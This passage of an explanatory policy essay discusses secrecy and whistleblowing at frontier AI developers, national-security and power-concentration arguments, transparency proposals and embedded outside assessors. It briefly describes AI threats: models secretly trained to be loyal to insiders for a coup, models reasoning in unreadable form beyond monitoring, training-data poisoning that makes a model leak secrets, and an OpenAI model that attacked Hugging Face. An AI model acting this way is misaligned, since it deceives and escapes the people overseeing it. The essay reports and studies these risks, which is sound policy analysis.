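Classification would mean employees could report problems to far fewer people. People who work with classified information can generally take a concern to a supervisor with the right clearance or to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. A 1998 law also lets intelligence staff and contractors take an urgent concern to Congress's intelligence committees, usually through an inspector general.

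In the earlier example of a California engineer who discovers an unannounced hacking model, classifying the model's abilities would bar the engineer from describing them to the state's attorney general. Even a lawyer would need a clearance to hear the details. The federal immunity from trade secret claims would not cover charges under the Espionage Act. The EU's whistleblower directive similarly leaves national rules on classified information in place.

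The engineer would also be easier to punish. A company that dismisses a whistleblower may have to defend its reasons in court. But if the government withdraws someone's clearance, they can no longer do the job, and courts have rarely reviewed the reasons since a Supreme Court decision in 1988. Federal law forbids withdrawing a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but the employee has to argue the case mostly within the executive branch, and the agency that decides may itself be using the model.

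Congress could avoid some of this by writing a law that classifies the method for training a model but not the model's dangerous abilities or safety test results, so that employees could still report both to a state regulator. The government would resist this for some models, such as one that can break encryption, because it would want to keep the ability itself secret.

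## Who gains and who loses if the channels close

Secrecy rules that keep a training method from a foreign state usually also keep information from domestic rivals, regulators and the public, who would each use it differently.

| Who learns it | What they could do with a training method | What they could do with news of a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier developer | Use it in a later model, after some months of work | Start building a model with the same ability |
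| A foreign state | Give it to a national AI company that has enough chips | Prepare defences, or build its own model |
| A small team | Little, unless the method is cheap to apply to a published model | Little |
| A regulator | Little | Ask for tests or restrictions |
| The public | Little | Put pressure on companies and officials |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on which insights should spread. They think the answer depends partly on the subject, since a technique for medical reasoning carries different risks from one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Most insights improve AI in general, and the researchers call it highly contested whether society gains or loses when those spread. They also note that someone who steals a method but lacks the chips to use it could sell it to someone who has them.

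### The argument from national security

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made a strong case for closing the channels. He expected American developers to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their methods secret, and he thought this advantage could easily be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he guessed that American limits on chip exports might triple Chinese developers' computing costs.

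He also thought a country with a lead of one or two years would have time to be careful about safety as it approached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while a country only one or two months ahead would have to race.

Even the lower end of his estimate, a tenfold advantage, would require a developer to keep almost everything it learned secret for over a year. By the earlier formula for effective compute, that advantage requires a lead of about 25 months if algorithms become three times more efficient each year, or 15 months if they become six times more efficient. In the illustrative model, a secret that 50 people know typically lasts three to five months.

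Aschenbrenner thought developers could do much better than that, because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. But trading firms commonly use long non-competes, which California doesn't allow.

He also predicted in 2024 that the United States would leak the key breakthroughs behind human-level AI to China within two years. DeepSeek published a reasoning method in that time, but the public evidence suggests it developed the method through its own research, what OpenAI had revealed by releasing a product, and possibly distillation. Stricter rules for OpenAI's staff would not have stopped any of these. Successful spying might leave no public evidence, so this case doesn't show that the risk was small.

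His argument for government involvement is more convincing. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security loses about five weeks a year to domestic competitors that don't. If every American company accepts it, none falls behind another, and the country keeps more of its lead over China.

Gilson's argument about non-competes has the same structure as Aschenbrenner's but reaches the opposite conclusion, that companies left to themselves restrict their staff too much. Both can be right, because Gilson considered what companies in one region learn from each other, while Aschenbrenner considered what a foreign state learns from all of them. A government could try to address both concerns by guarding against foreign spies and recruiters while leaving researchers free to move between American companies.

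That compromise makes leaks abroad more likely, because each company that learns a secret adds people who could reveal it. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance per year of revealing it abroad. If 50 people at one company know it, the chance that it gets out within a year is about 39%. If 50 people at each of two more companies learn it, the chance rises to 78%.

The safety argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead to be careful, which secrecy doesn't ensure. OpenAI's executives, for example, reportedly put release dates ahead of employees' security warnings. Competition between American companies could keep up the pressure to release quickly even if China were far behind.

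### The argument from concentrated power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) are more concerned about who controls the best AI within a country. They describe three ways a small group could use it to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. A developer's leaders could train models to be secretly loyal to them and supply those models to the army. Or a few insiders could have sole use of a model that is better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

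Some AI researchers have similar worries. Power concentration came up in six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and one former frontier researcher feared that the first company to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the field. Seven interviewees thought a government might step in to stop a company from keeping such models to itself, which officials can do only if they know the models exist.

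Job moves and leaks mostly help against a few insiders having sole use of a model, because they let other developers build a comparable one. They help only if the other developers finish before the insiders act. A secret loyalty is harder to expose, because a rival that learns a training method doesn't learn whom the original developer trained its own model to serve. Someone who has seen the training has to report it. None of these channels would do much against a president who openly replaces soldiers with AI.

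If leaks let two other rich developers catch up with the leader, each could help defend against the others' hacking models, and customers who distrusted one could buy from another. That would be a check on any single company. But computing power still limits who can use a leaked method, so the three companies might have most of the world's best AI between them. If all three were American, one government could pressure all of them at once.

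Protecting a national lead can make this problem worse. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to vet and closely monitor the few dozen people who need to know each breakthrough. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a group that small unless someone outside it can see what it is doing. The Manhattan Project's secrecy didn't stop Soviet spies, but it did keep most members of Congress from knowing that the project existed.

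### The argument for publishing methods

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, wants most of what AI developers now hide to be made public. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he expected that a company that built human-level AI would keep it secret for some months, and that only its leaders, security staff and a few research teams would know what it could do. His group, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed a deal in which the United States and China would slow AI development, verify each other's compliance and let the technology spread widely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

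The group's *ai 2040 transparency plan* describes its preferred version, total research transparency. Nearly all code, experiments and training methods would be open to everyone. The weights and some of the data would stay in guarded data centres, where outsiders could pay to run experiments on unfinished models.

The data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, which is enough to describe nearly any algorithm. A thief using the whole connection would need about 12 days to copy a one-terabyte model. Anyone could read a public copy of everything the data centres sent out, so the theft would be easier to notice.

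The plan compares this with two stricter systems and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each.

| System | Who sees the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors on site; others see edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | The same people, but they cannot leave the site or send information out | 14% |

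The AI Futures Project says it has no security expertise, so these numbers are weak evidence, but they fit with how hard it is to stop people from repeating what they remember. If the numbers are roughly right, doing the research at a secured site achieves fairly little as long as researchers still go home.

The main argument for openness is that regulators would make better decisions. The experts who know most about a new model now usually work for the company that wants to use it. Under the plan, academics and competitors could check the company's safety claims, and anyone could look for signs that the company had trained a secret loyalty into a model.

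Openness would also reduce the reward for taking risks. Developers can now monitor much of a model's reasoning because the model writes it in ordinary language. A company might gain an advantage by letting its model reason in numbers that people can't read, and its competitors might feel forced to do the same. The company would have less reason to develop this method if everyone could copy it immediately.

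The plan would let more methods reach covert projects, on the view that bad regulation is the greater danger. It relies on the deal with China to limit what anyone does with the methods. If a company published everything without such a deal, careful and careless developers would benefit alike. Cheaper training would also make the deal harder to enforce.

Companies might also avoid studying their models' bad behaviour if they had to publish the results. The leading developers would lose much of their advantage, and the US government would have to give up part of its lead. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made the point about the US lead in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* and expected the world to settle for a weaker arrangement based on outside auditors.

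### When AI agents do more of the research

AI may soon do much of the work that now requires researchers to know a company's methods. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2025, and 15 of them distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out. They often expected that having the ideas would be harder for AI. One professor thought companies would try to remove people from the process "by all means" once people slowed it down.

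If agents take over this work, fewer people will need to know each method. Many of the interviewees already expected developers to reserve models that speed up AI research for internal use. A company could then have a stronger model than outsiders knew about, and fewer employees who could tell them.

The table below illustrates the effect using the earlier formulas and the same invented values for job moves. Each person who knows about a hidden danger is assumed to have a 5% chance of reporting it.

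| People who know | Rediscovery rate | Median life of a secret method | Chance that someone reports the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 a year | 3.3 months | 92% |
| 5 | 0.2 a year | 24 months | 23% |
| 5 | 1 a year | 7.2 months | 23% |
| 5 | 3 a year | 2.6 months | 23% |

Automation helps keep a method secret only if rivals can't automate their own research equally well. If rivals' agents raise the rate of rediscovery from one a year to three, the method stays secret for slightly less time than it did when 50 people knew it. If only the leader has such agents, the method could stay secret much longer.

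Whistleblowing suffers in either case. A rival's agents can rediscover a training method, but not that another company hid a dangerous test result. Outsiders' knowledge of how a company behaves may therefore disappear first, even if its methods keep spreading.

Buck and Anders think gossip might also dry up if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, and that the public might learn about important decisions only after the company can no longer reverse them.

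AI tools could also undermine secrecy. An employee whose AI assistant has poorly restricted access might learn more from it than a whole team could have told them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that someone could plant text in a model's training data that later makes the model reveal secrets. Still, limiting what an assistant can read is easier than policing conversations between people.

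### Assessors inside the company

Developers have recently begun to let outside assessors see secret information and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because that would include commercially sensitive information, such as information about training, and information that could help malicious people.

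Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company can make METR remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but not what Anthropic removed.

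These terms should usually let METR warn that a model is dangerous without telling rivals how to build it. They work less well if the danger comes from the model's design, for example if its architecture lets it reason in a form that people can't read. In an earlier METR review, all four participating developers said their models didn't have such an architecture, and METR could report that. A company whose model did have one might want to remove that fact from the report.

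That review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This gave readers some reason to trust the conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

But secrecy made the review harder. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR had to justify each question by linking it to a specific risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. In a related exercise, one employee spent three weeks hiding his findings from his manager. Once METR could consult more people, they raised many points that the small group had not considered.

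OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement in November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has an agreed scope:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or that of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can explain publicly what limits applied to its work.
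- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the pilots fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September. An assessor with a narrow scope may never learn about a model outside that scope.

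Early access for outside testers also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem that led an OpenAI model to attack Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. If a company never plans to release a model, outsiders may not get even a finished version to test.

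Embedded assessors could also give worried employees someone to talk to. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. An engineer who discovered an unannounced hacking model could tell METR without first deciding whether the company had broken a law. By contrast, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation. But California's whistleblower law does not name METR as a recipient of disclosures, so an employee who speaks to it must rely mainly on the company's promise.

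Secrets can now also get out through the assessors. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could later take jobs at a competitor. OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. If those periods stop an assessor in California from joining a rival, they might conflict with the state's ban on non-competes.

The assessors' independence is harder to judge. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. But Gyges points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. These ties would matter less if outsiders could check all of METR's evidence, but secrecy prevents that.

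Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR can publish a warning, but it can't make the company stop using a model, and the company could end METR's access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings don't affect a company's decisions. A law could require developers to admit assessors and let them report urgent dangers to a regulator in confidence. Rivals would then learn less than from a public warning, and the company couldn't end the assessors' access in response to unwelcome findings.
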